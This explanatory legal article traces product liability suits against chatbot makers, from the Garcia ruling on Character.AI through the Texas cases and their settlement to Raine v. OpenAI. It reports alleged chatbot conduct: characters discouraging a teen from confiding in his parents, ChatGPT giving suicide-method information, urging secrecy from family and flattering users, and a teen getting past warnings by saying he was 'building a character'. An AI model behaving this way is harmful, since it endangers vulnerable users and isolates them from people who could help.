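# Product Liability Suits Against Chatbot Makers After Garcia, Including Raine v. OpenAI

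## Product liability law and the Garcia ruling of May 2025

Since late 2024, families and users in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots, arguing that a chatbot is a defective product that injured or killed someone. Many of the suits follow a suicide; others concern delusions or violence against third parties. The suits rely on state tort law, the rules on compensation for injuries, which mostly predates chatbots. Judges developed its product liability branch around things like cars and drugs.

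In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations that represent her. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters. On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of her claims go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Plaintiffs and defendants in later cases rely on that order, and people on both sides have overstated what it decided.

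### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. Strict product liability covers injuries caused by a defective product and does not require proof that the maker was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant sold the product commercially, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. *From Dolls to Downloads*, from Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a bottle of soda that explodes as someone puts it in the fridge. Under strict liability, the injured person can recover damages even if the bottler was careful.

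The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law that courts may choose to adopt, divides product defects into three categories. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one copy, which "departs from its intended design", in the wording reprinted by Open Casebook. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan and is therefore present in every copy. Failure to warn is the claim that a product was dangerous because its maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or could have known about. Families suing chatbot makers plead design defect and failure to warn because they object to how the company built the chatbot for everyone.

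Courts use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility (or risk-benefit) test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given the available alternatives. The consumer-expectations test has a reputation for favouring plaintiffs, and its critics call it vague and easy for juries to misuse. About half the states have dropped or restricted it in favour of risk-utility, according to Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024).

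The Third Restatement is stricter still because it requires a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable harm. CALI's textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* describes a long controversy over whether plaintiffs should have to prove one. In chatbot cases, the difficulty of meeting this requirement could depend on the alternative proposed. An age check is easy to specify, but a model that would have replied better in one particular conversation is much harder to specify because a given output does not trace back to any specific piece of programming, as the National Law Review points out in *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

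A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must separately show that a warning would have made a difference. In Florida, the claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the warnings the product carried or already knew of the danger.

Whether a chatbot is a product or a service matters because strict liability applies only to products. A company that persuades a court that its chatbot is a service avoids strict liability but must still answer the negligence claim, which does not depend on that classification.

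Courts traditionally thought of products as tangible things, such as the car, water heater and chair listed as examples in the Second Restatement, and refused to treat ideas as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired her son's killer, and a federal court in Connecticut dismissed the case partly because the harm came from the game's expressive content. Judges have disagreed about whether apps are products. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook closer to a service, while a federal court in the same state, handling the mass litigation over social media addiction, considered each challenged function separately. A Florida trial court had already treated the Lyft app as a product in 2022. The plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, alleged that the app was defective because it distracted drivers, a claim unrelated to any idea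 the app expresses.

### Early rulings and federal shields

The *Garcia* ruling decided a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end a claim early because the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. The equivalent in California state courts is a demurrer. The judge takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and, in federal court, asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. A plaintiff who survives the motion has not proved any facts but can go on to discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment on the evidence. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that suits over health-related AI, among which it counts the Character.AI cases, had generally produced no findings on the merits.

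Two federal protections can defeat a claim that state law would otherwise allow. The first is Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability as publishers of content supplied by others. It does not cover content the service helped to create. When the Congressional Research Service published *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it was unsettled whether chatbot output counted as such content, because the model writes new text but draws on other people's data and answers a user's prompt.

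The First Amendment limits the power of government, including courts, to penalise speech, and it protects recipients of speech as well as speakers. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, relied on it heavily. In a motion quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that courts consistently dismiss suits that blame media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide.

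### The facts alleged in Garcia

The following facts are Garcia's allegations. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Until August 2024, their app was rated for children twelve and over. That month, the company announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which also rehired the founders.

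Setzer started using the app in April 2023. He grew most attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote that he felt he had fallen in love with her. He spent more time alone, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. He died in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character.

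Garcia sued the company, both founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Judge Anne Conway's rulings on the main claims were these:

| Claim | Result | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design defect | Went forward | Alleged defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks |
| Strict liability, failure to warn | Went forward | Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers |
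| Negligence | Went forward | Release of the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence per se (breach of a safety statute) | Went forward | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats broke a Florida law on simulated sexual activity online |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Went forward | Characters that insisted they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Went forward | Subscription fees and personal data that Setzer gave up |
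| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, with no leave to amend | No physical contact, and conduct directed at Setzer and not at his mother |

The wrongful-death claim also survived. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request, and the founders could renew their objection to the court's jurisdiction after 90 days.

The negligence ruling deserves more attention than commentators have given it, because it would stand even if the app were a service. Florida law ordinarily imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless the defendant has that person in custody. Garcia's lawyers argued that control over the app was a substitute for custody, but Conway noted that they cited no authority for this. She instead based the duty on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions.

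Google stayed in the case on two theories, that it had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing and that it had made a defective component. Conway wrote that mere use of technology similar to Google's published work would not be enough for the component claim. The claim survived because of the allegation that Google had contributed its own intellectual property and the computing infrastructure that the app could not run without. Law professor Goldman therefore reads the ruling too broadly in his critique, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, when he worries that the component theory could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for whatever others build with it.

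### Design on one side, expression on the other

Conway held that the app is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in" the app, as opposed to ideas or expressions within it. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the characters wrote, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design, alleging that it did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and gave the characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that although the conversations may have harmed Setzer, the alleged design defects made those conversations possible.

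Goldman considers the line illusory because nobody can discuss a defect in the app without discussing what the app does, and because designing an app is itself a form of expression. The objection is weak against a missing age check, which a judge can describe without quoting any messages. It is much stronger against the human mannerisms. Garcia's examples include characters that stutter to convey nervousness or write "Uhm", and those design choices consist entirely of words. The court did not say how to classify such features, and at this stage it did not need to.

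The Congressional Research Service slightly overstates how far the court narrowed the product claim when it reports that the court "dismissed" the parts that rested on the chatbot's expressions. Conway limited the sense in which the app is a product but left the product claims standing. The only claim she dismissed over Garcia's objection was the one for emotional distress.

### What the court held on speech

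Character Technologies won the first of the speech ruling's two parts. Conway held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor assert the rights of the young men it could not serve.

But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output is speech, and it relied mostly on analogies to video games and people's interactions on social media, which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that what matters is how a chatbot resembles those media, and that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). She found more help in a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked, without answering, whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about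 content to a language model. Conway concluded only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

Goldman finds this plainly wrong, since speech is words strung together, and thinks the real question is who the speaker is. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory. That criticism is fair, because the reasoning is thin for such a large question. Still, Conway only declined to decide the point in the defendants' favor. She did not decide it against them, and they could have raised it again at summary judgment.

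The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* is therefore wrong about speech and too simple about products. Groups on both sides have made similar mistakes. Tech Justice Law says the judge concluded that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires. She did not, and she agreed with the defendants that the intent requirement Garcia proposed belongs to a test for conduct, not words. In a brief urging an immediate appeal, NetChoice, a technology industry group, described the decision as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI output. The order does not mention Section 230, so *Garcia* offers no guidance on it.

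### A ruling that binds no other court

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge denies a motion to dismiss. The judge can permit an appeal if the case depends on a debatable question of law and an early answer might end the case sooner. Character Technologies asked for that permission, with support from FIRE and NetChoice, and Conway refused on 15 July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to work through the factual allegations to review her ruling. A settlement later ended the case.

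A federal trial court's ruling binds no other court, and Conway was applying Florida product law, which a judge deciding a claim under California law need not follow. Other judges may still find her order, 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157, persuasive. Its distinction between design and expression also matches how lawyers now argue these cases. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), plaintiffs increasingly target guardrails, default settings, escalation procedures and marketing, while defendants try to turn the same claims back into disputes about speech. OpenAI has since described ChatGPT in court filings as a service.

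## The Texas suits against Character.AI, December 2024 to January 2026

On 9 December 2024, seven weeks after Garcia sued in Florida, the same lawyers brought a second case against Character Technologies in federal court in Marshall, Texas. Two mothers sued under their initials on behalf of their children, both of whom were alive. A.F. represented J.F., a 17-year-old boy with autism, and A.R. represented B.R., an 11-year-old girl. The defendants were the same as in Florida.

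### What the families alleged

*Testimony of A.F.* (2025), which J.F.'s mother later gave to a Senate subcommittee, includes the complaint and the company's main motion as exhibits. The following details are the families' allegations. J.F.'s parents did not allow social media, limited his screen time and set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI was rated 12+, and J.F. began using it without their knowledge in about April 2023, when he was 15. He stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and had panic attacks. When his mother took his phone that October, he punched and bit her. She found the app a week later.

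In one chat, a character described harming itself and wrote that "it felt good for a moment". J.F. later began to harm himself. When he planned to tell his parents, a character replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care". Other characters sent him sexual messages or disparaged his church. After he complained about screen limits, one wrote that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children who kill their parents after years of abuse. The lawyers describe the message as telling him that murder was a reasonable response, which overstates it.

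B.R. was nine when an older child showed her the app. Her mother alleges that B.R. used it for almost two years, that it repeatedly exposed her to sexualised conversations and that she developed sexualised behaviour early as a result. The complaint gives much less detail for her side of the case and, as the company pointed out, does not identify a single message she received.

Character.AI declined to comment on the suit but told NPR that it had a separate model for teenagers that was less likely to produce sensitive content (*Lawsuit*, Michigan Public). Google stressed that it was a separate company from Character.AI.

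### From messages to design

To bring a design case, the lawyers had to connect the messages to decisions the company had made about the whole app. They attributed the replies that inflamed J.F.'s anger at his parents to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. They blamed the sycophancy on training that puts too much weight on what users like to hear. They also compared the character's confession of self-harm to the way groomers share secrets, a pattern they called "likely represented" in the training data. They would have needed discovery to support that guess about the data.

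The plaintiffs' lawyers had a stronger argument about the missing safeguards. One character did ask J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again, and suggested a hotline. The lawyers cited this reply to argue that a safeguard built into the app would have worked whichever character he was talking to. They also pleaded that the company itself produced the characters' words, to keep Section 230 out of the case. The company instead described the claims as alleging that the children were "harmed by the content of their conversations".

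The complaint had ten counts. Four alleged defective design and failure to warn, with one count in strict liability and one in negligence for each. The other six alleged breach of laws protecting minors from sexual abuse and solicitation, violation of the federal children's privacy statute, aiding and abetting (against Google alone), intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, and deceptive trade practices under Texas law.

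Besides damages, the families asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the defendants could show they had fixed its defects. They also asked for filters on what users typed and what the characters wrote, limits on the use of minors' data, and "algorithmic disgorgement", the deletion of models built with improperly obtained data. These requests made more sense here than in a case about a past death, because the mothers alleged that both children would go back to the app if they could.

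The lawyers had evidently adapted the Florida complaint, since the Texas version has Garcia's case number on its first page and twice seeks wrongful-death damages, although nobody had died. The actual claims were for psychological harm, J.F.'s self-harm, and the cost of past and future care. The families therefore did not have to explain why a company should answer for a suicide. But they did have to separate the app's effects from other possible causes of an adolescent's problems, and their evidence in the complaint was mainly the messages and each child's decline after starting to use the app. J.F. could also be questioned. By September 2025 he was living in a residential treatment centre, and his mother told the senators that the company had compelled him to give a deposition there against the advice of his mental health team.

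### The safer-alternative-design rule

Design defect claims are harder to prove in Texas than in Florida. Under section 82.005 of the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a plaintiff alleging a design defect must prove that the defect was a "producing cause" of the injury and that a safer alternative design existed. The alternative must be one that would, in reasonable probability, have prevented the injury or significantly reduced its risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the maker's control.

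A plaintiff cannot avoid the rule by pleading negligence, because the chapter covers any suit over a defective product, whatever the legal theory. But the chapter applies only to products, so a ruling that the app was a service might have spared the families from having to prove an alternative design in their negligence claims.

The complaint lists more than a dozen alternatives, and the first is to restrict the app to adults. For J.F., that proposal would have had to pass each part of the test:

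- **Reducing the risk.** With an adult rating, Apple's parental controls would have stopped J.F. from downloading the app. But the company said that it had no mobile app until 23 May 2023, so if J.F. really started in April, he must have used the website, where Apple's rating made no difference. An age check on the account itself would cover both routes, but it would have to be a serious one. According to the company, J.F. signed up under a false name and disguised his email address.
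- **Preserving usefulness.** Adults would lose almost nothing. Minors would lose the whole product, and the statute does not specify whose use counts.
- **Feasibility.** An adult rating was plainly possible, since the company adopted a 17+ rating in July 2024. It later barred under-18s from open-ended chat altogether, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The awkward question is the date. A car leaves its maker's control when it is sold, whereas a chatbot keeps running on the company's servers and keeps changing.
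- **Causation.** The family would still have to show that the app caused J.F.'s decline.

This alternative looks provable for J.F., at least if the check was on the account. Some of the others look much weaker, such as the complaint's proposal that characters avoid the words "I" and "me", expressions of emotion, and personal stories. Those changes might reduce a child's attachment, but the company could have argued that they would substantially impair conversation with characters, which is what the app is for.

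### Should AI makers face strict liability at all?

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thinks courts should not impose strict liability for AI. In a passage that JURIST quotes, he calls doing so "epistemological arrogance" because it presumes that judges know enough to weigh all the consequences. The harm in a lawsuit is visible, but the benefits of an AI system are often spread out and unnoticed, so courts that see only the harm could discourage systems that do far more good than damage.

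The plaintiffs' side replies that liability is how society makes other products safer. A.F. told the senators that seatbelts had not stopped innovation in cars, and she asserts in her complaint that safer chatbots would cost little or nothing more to make. The Center for Humane Technology, which advises the families' lawyers, argues in *Litigation Case Study* that treating AI as a product gives injured people clear recourse against the company. Its policy director, Camille Carlton, said in a Tech Justice Law Project press release that developers were racing to gain users and collect data, which suggests that they will not slow down for safety on their own.

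McGinnis's objection is strongest against a rule that would make a company pay for any harm its AI causes. Texas has no such rule for design claims. A Texas jury compares the product with a specific alternative and must consider how much less useful the alternative would be, so it need not judge the value of AI in general. The seatbelt comparison also has a weakness. Seatbelts leave a car otherwise unchanged, so the comparison suits an age check well, but a companion chatbot without its human manner is a different product, and McGinnis's worry about lost benefits has more force there.

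### Six months in arbitration

The court in Marshall never reached these questions. On 10 March 2025, Character Technologies asked it to send the dispute to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge and jury. The company relied on its terms of service. It said that J.F. had ticked a box accepting them when he opened an account on 1 July 2023, and that B.R. had clicked a sign-up button next to a notice about them on 19 August 2024. These dates do not match the complaint's account of when the children started using the app, and the company suggested that the children might have used it without accounts or had other accounts.

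Minors can generally cancel their contracts, and the mothers had done so on their children's behalf in the complaint. The company pointed to a clause in its terms that left "all issues" to the arbitrator, including whether the arbitration agreement was enforceable. Under federal law, a court must enforce such a clause unless the other side specifically challenges it. Because the mothers had cancelled the whole contract, the company argued that an arbitrator had to decide whether the cancellation was valid. It cited two federal appeals courts that had ruled this way on minors' contracts.

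In case the judge decided the point himself, the company also argued that a minor may not cancel a contract while keeping its benefits. It noted that someone had used B.R.'s account as late as 31 December 2024, after the suit began. It also quoted the complaint's statement that J.F. would return to the app at the first chance. The families had offered that statement as a sign of addiction, but the company cited it as evidence that he wanted to keep the contract's benefits.

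Magistrate Judge Roy Payne granted the request in April 2025, along with those of the founders and Google. His brief order referred only to reasons he had given orally, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). The lawsuit was put on hold.

A.F. told the Senate that the company had forced her family into arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100, then refused to take part once the family filed. She also said it had warned them that they would otherwise be stuck in appeals for years. In its motion, the company asked the court to halt the case during any appeal if it lost, which gives some support to her last claim.

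Two weeks after her testimony, one of the two families told the court it had won a partial arbitration award (Mealey's, *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay*, 2025). The arbitrator had found that the arbitration provision did not cover one minor's claims, and the magistrate judge lifted the stay on those claims in October (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025).

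Mealey's does not name the minor, but it was probably J.F., because his mother had described a recent deposition and an arbitration already under way. The order covered only one child, and the other's claims apparently remained on hold until the settlement.

The arbitrator's reasons are not public either, so it is unclear whether the cancellation succeeded or the clause did not cover these claims. Companies cannot count on such clauses to hold against children. *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2025) cites *Bishop v. SZ DJI*, a September 2025 case from the same federal district, as an example of the problems with click-to-accept terms when a minor downloads an app. Still, the clause had kept at least one family out of court for six months.

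### The settlements of January 2026

While the Texas case was on hold, families filed three more federal suits against Character Technologies and Google on 15 and 16 September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children*, 2025). Two of them were *Montoya v. Character Technologies* in Colorado and *P.J. v. Character Technologies* in New York (both listed by Law360, 2025). One of the complaints accused the programmers of designing the app to abuse children and then marketing it to them as safe.

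On 6 January 2026, the parties in Texas jointly asked the court to pause the suit because of a settlement they expected to resolve the similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). A filing in Garcia's case the next day, quoted by the newspaper Dawn, described a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims". Clare Duffy of CNN reported that four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, had also settled, and that the founders and Google were part of the agreement in Garcia's case.

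The Associated Press (2026) reported that the filings did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements. The public therefore does not know how much the families received, who paid, or whether the companies promised to change anything.

The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST. In the other states, the parties asked for stays, MLex reported in *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026). A stay only pauses a case, and public reports do not make clear whether the Texas court later formally dismissed *A.F.*

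The settlement ended *A.F.* without a trial, an appeal or a ruling on the merits. No judge decided whether Character.AI is a product under Texas law, or whether an adults-only app would have counted as a safer alternative design, so later Texas plaintiffs have no ruling from the case to cite on either question.

Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The bankruptcy could affect the families if the company still owed them money under the settlements. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, or whether Google had agreed to pay, because the terms are secret.

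## Raine v. OpenAI: the complaint and the answer, August to November 2025

Matthew and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, while the Texas families were in arbitration. The suit was the first of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whom the family hoped to name later.

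### What the family alleges

This account comes from the *Complaint* (2025), which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, wrote with the Tech Justice Law Project. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and history homework. Late that autumn he told it that he felt lonely and saw life as meaningless. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". From January it answered his questions about methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. The conversations continued after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts.

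Several of the quoted messages concern his family. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it asked him to keep the sign hidden. In his last days, ChatGPT offered to help him write a note to his parents, and on the last night it assessed a photograph of his preparations. His parents found the chats when they searched his devices after his death.

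The lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. By March he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

The lawyers present these figures as what OpenAI's systems recorded in real time, but do not explain how they obtained the scores before discovery. They may have run Adam's saved chats through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers. If so, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected. The same software gave his final photograph a self-harm score of 0%.

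### The claims and the features under attack

The family pleaded seven causes of action:

1. Strict liability for design defect
2. Strict liability for failure to warn
3. Negligent design
4. Negligent failure to warn
5. Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law
6. Wrongful death, for the parents' own losses
7. A survival action, for claims Adam could have brought had he lived

In the fifth claim, the lawyers argue that OpenAI's business practices violated the criminal ban on encouraging suicide and the rules against practising psychotherapy without a licence. Besides damages, the parents want a court order requiring age verification, parental consent for minors, alerts to parents, refusals that users cannot get around, and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods.

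The design claims concern GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model Adam used. Its memory feature, on by default, stored personal details and used them to shape later replies. It also used human-like phrases such as "I'm here for you". The lawyers could support the sycophancy claim with OpenAI's own admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". They also allege that OpenAI built the model to prolong conversations, which in Adam's case eventually exceeded 650 messages a day, and that no safeguard ever ended one.

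The family blames some of this on a rushed release. According to the complaint, Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI allegedly squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Part of the evidence comes from the company's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, so that part does not directly show that OpenAI did too little self-harm testing.

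The test results bear more directly on Adam's case. In August 2025, OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-5, a later model, that included scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions when tested with single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lawyers write that the report "suggests" OpenAI tested GPT-4o only with single prompts before release. The published scores do not prove this. In its answer, OpenAI maintained that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing.

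### What the October amendment added

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, dated 22 October 2025, keeps the same seven claims. Its main addition is a history of the rules OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT's behaviour, which the company now calls the Model Spec:

| Date | Rule on self-harm | The family's reading |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
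| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, point them to support, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule to increase engagement |
| February 2025 | Self-harm comes under "take extra care in risky situations" and no longer under disallowed content | OpenAI weakened the protection again, two months before Adam died |

The 2022 wording is narrower than the lawyers' reading of it, because someone who writes that he feels suicidal is not asking for content that promotes suicide. The later versions also did not permit what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Adam, since the amended complaint quotes the February 2025 rules, under which ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary from the plaintiffs' side, wrongly describes that prohibition as downgraded in February.

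OpenAI had replaced the refusal rule four months before Adam became a regular user, so only the February change came during his months of use. *News Alert* supports the lawyers' claim about the February change's effect with monthly figures. In January Adam had a few dozen chats a day, 1.6% of them with self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, 17% of them with such language. That would be about 50 a day, compared with some 20 flagged messages a week, so the lawyers must have used a much broader definition here than the moderation software did. The increase is consistent with their theory, but also with Adam's condition getting worse for other reasons.

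The family's lawyers also cited a blog post from the day the family sued, in which OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", without giving a date. For the failure-to-warn claims, the family needs evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem, or could have known, before Adam died.

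In the amendment, the lawyers added evidence that OpenAI chose the rules deliberately, but no claim for an intentional wrong. They still allege "conscious disregard" for safety, as they did in August. The change is therefore smaller than *News Alert* suggests when it describes a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". TIME (2025) reported that the new theory could raise the damages and that the lawyers would have to prove OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

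### California's two tests for a defective design

Adam's parents would have an easier time proving a design defect in California than the Texas families had. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs prove a design defect by either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the burden shifts to the maker to justify the design. The California Court of Appeal's *Moreno v. Fey Manufacturing Corp* (1983) applies the same rule. Jurors can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost.

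The shift in the burden of proof, which Texas plaintiffs do not get, can matter before trial. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2002), the California Court of Appeal reversed a summary judgment for Honda, partly because Honda had offered no evidence on risks and benefits.

The consumer-expectations test applies only to products whose minimum safety users can judge from everyday experience. The California Supreme Court set that limit in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), a case about how a car's structure behaved in a collision. Under an accompanying rule, which the California Court of Appeal quoted in *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), plaintiffs may not call experts to say what ordinary consumers expect. Courts can reach different results even for similar products. The *Pruitt* court refused to apply the test to an air bag, whereas the *McCabe* court thought it could apply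 to one in a frontal crash.

Relying on the consumer expectations test alone is risky. The California Court of Appeal (2026) ruled against a woman whose two-year-old had started her Tesla, because she relied only on that test and did not show that it applied. The Raines plead both tests.

### The copyright comparison under each test

The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or a whole book, and that OpenAI chose not to block self-harm conversations in the same way. They say the copyright safeguard stops the conversation, but their examples show only refusals of single requests. When Adam asked for a picture of a famous person, ChatGPT declined and invited him to ask for something else. The comparison is therefore good evidence that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse questions about methods of self-harm, but weaker evidence that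 the company had a working way to end conversations.

Under the consumer-expectations test, the Raines would first have to persuade the judge that ordinary users have clear expectations about a chatbot's minimum safety. They would then argue that nobody expects a homework helper to give a 16-year-old information about suicide methods. OpenAI could answer that everyday experience doesn't teach users how a language model behaves over thousands of messages, and that this is a technical matter, like the car's structure in *Soule*. The copyright comparison adds little here, because the test concerns what users expect, not what engineers could have built.

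It matters much more under the risk-benefit test. The Raines would have to show that the missing block was a substantial factor in Adam's death. OpenAI could argue that he would have rephrased his questions or looked elsewhere. The family could reply that another source would not have asked him to hide his plans from his parents.

If the family succeeded on causation, OpenAI would have to prove that leaving out the block did more good than harm. *Barker* requires the benefits of "the challenged design" to outweigh its risks, so evidence of ChatGPT's general usefulness would not be enough. OpenAI would need evidence that a block would often stop novelists, students or people who wanted to talk about their feelings, or that cutting off a person in crisis is itself dangerous. ChatGPT's refusals of copyright requests would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that refusing was impossible, although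 it could argue that a request for lyrics is easier to recognise than a suicidal user.

Going by Adam's scores, a block set at 90% confidence would have acted on 23 of his messages, and one set at 50% would have acted on 181. Neither would have caught the final photograph, and the lower setting would presumably also interrupt more people who were in no danger.

OpenAI could reasonably argue against ending every conversation that mentions suicide. It would have a much weaker argument against refusing to give information about methods while referring the user to a person who can help. The family's lawyers cite an open letter in which clinicians asked for a similar referral, an immediate message that ChatGPT is not human and that the user should contact someone they trust or call 988, the US crisis line.

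All of this assumes that a court treats ChatGPT as a product, which OpenAI denies.

### OpenAI's answer of 25 November

OpenAI filed its answer three months after the suit began. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report, quotes the company's main defences. The table compares them with the family's position, which comes partly from the amended complaint filed a month before the answer.

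| Defence | OpenAI's position | The family's position |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" caused or contributed to his death | He used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work, and his use was foreseeable |
| Terms of use | Minors need a parent's consent, and users may not use ChatGPT for self-harm or bypass its safeguards | OpenAI did not verify ages, and ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16 |
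| Limitation of liability | Users accept that they use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" | OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe and did not warn of its dangers |
| Pre-existing risk | Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT | ChatGPT validated those thoughts and drew him away from his family |
| Referrals to help | ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, and he got around the safeguards | ChatGPT kept talking after its warnings, and often gave none |

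Adam's parents agree with OpenAI that he got past the warnings. They say he did so easily, by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". The two sides disagree about who was at fault. California expects makers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI will struggle to call this use unforeseeable when its own terms forbid it. A jury could still assign part of the fault to Adam and reduce the damages.

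The limitation of liability looks like the weakest defence, at least against the strict liability claims. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not escape strict liability to an injured buyer through a contract that limited its responsibility. Because Adam was a minor, his parents could also try to cancel the contract, as the Texas mothers did.

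Adam's history is a more serious problem for the family. The amended complaint quotes him saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That does not defeat the claim, because the family needs to prove only that the defect was a substantial factor, not that it was the sole cause. But it gives OpenAI another explanation for each sign of decline. OpenAI also blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", which invites jurors to examine the parents' conduct.

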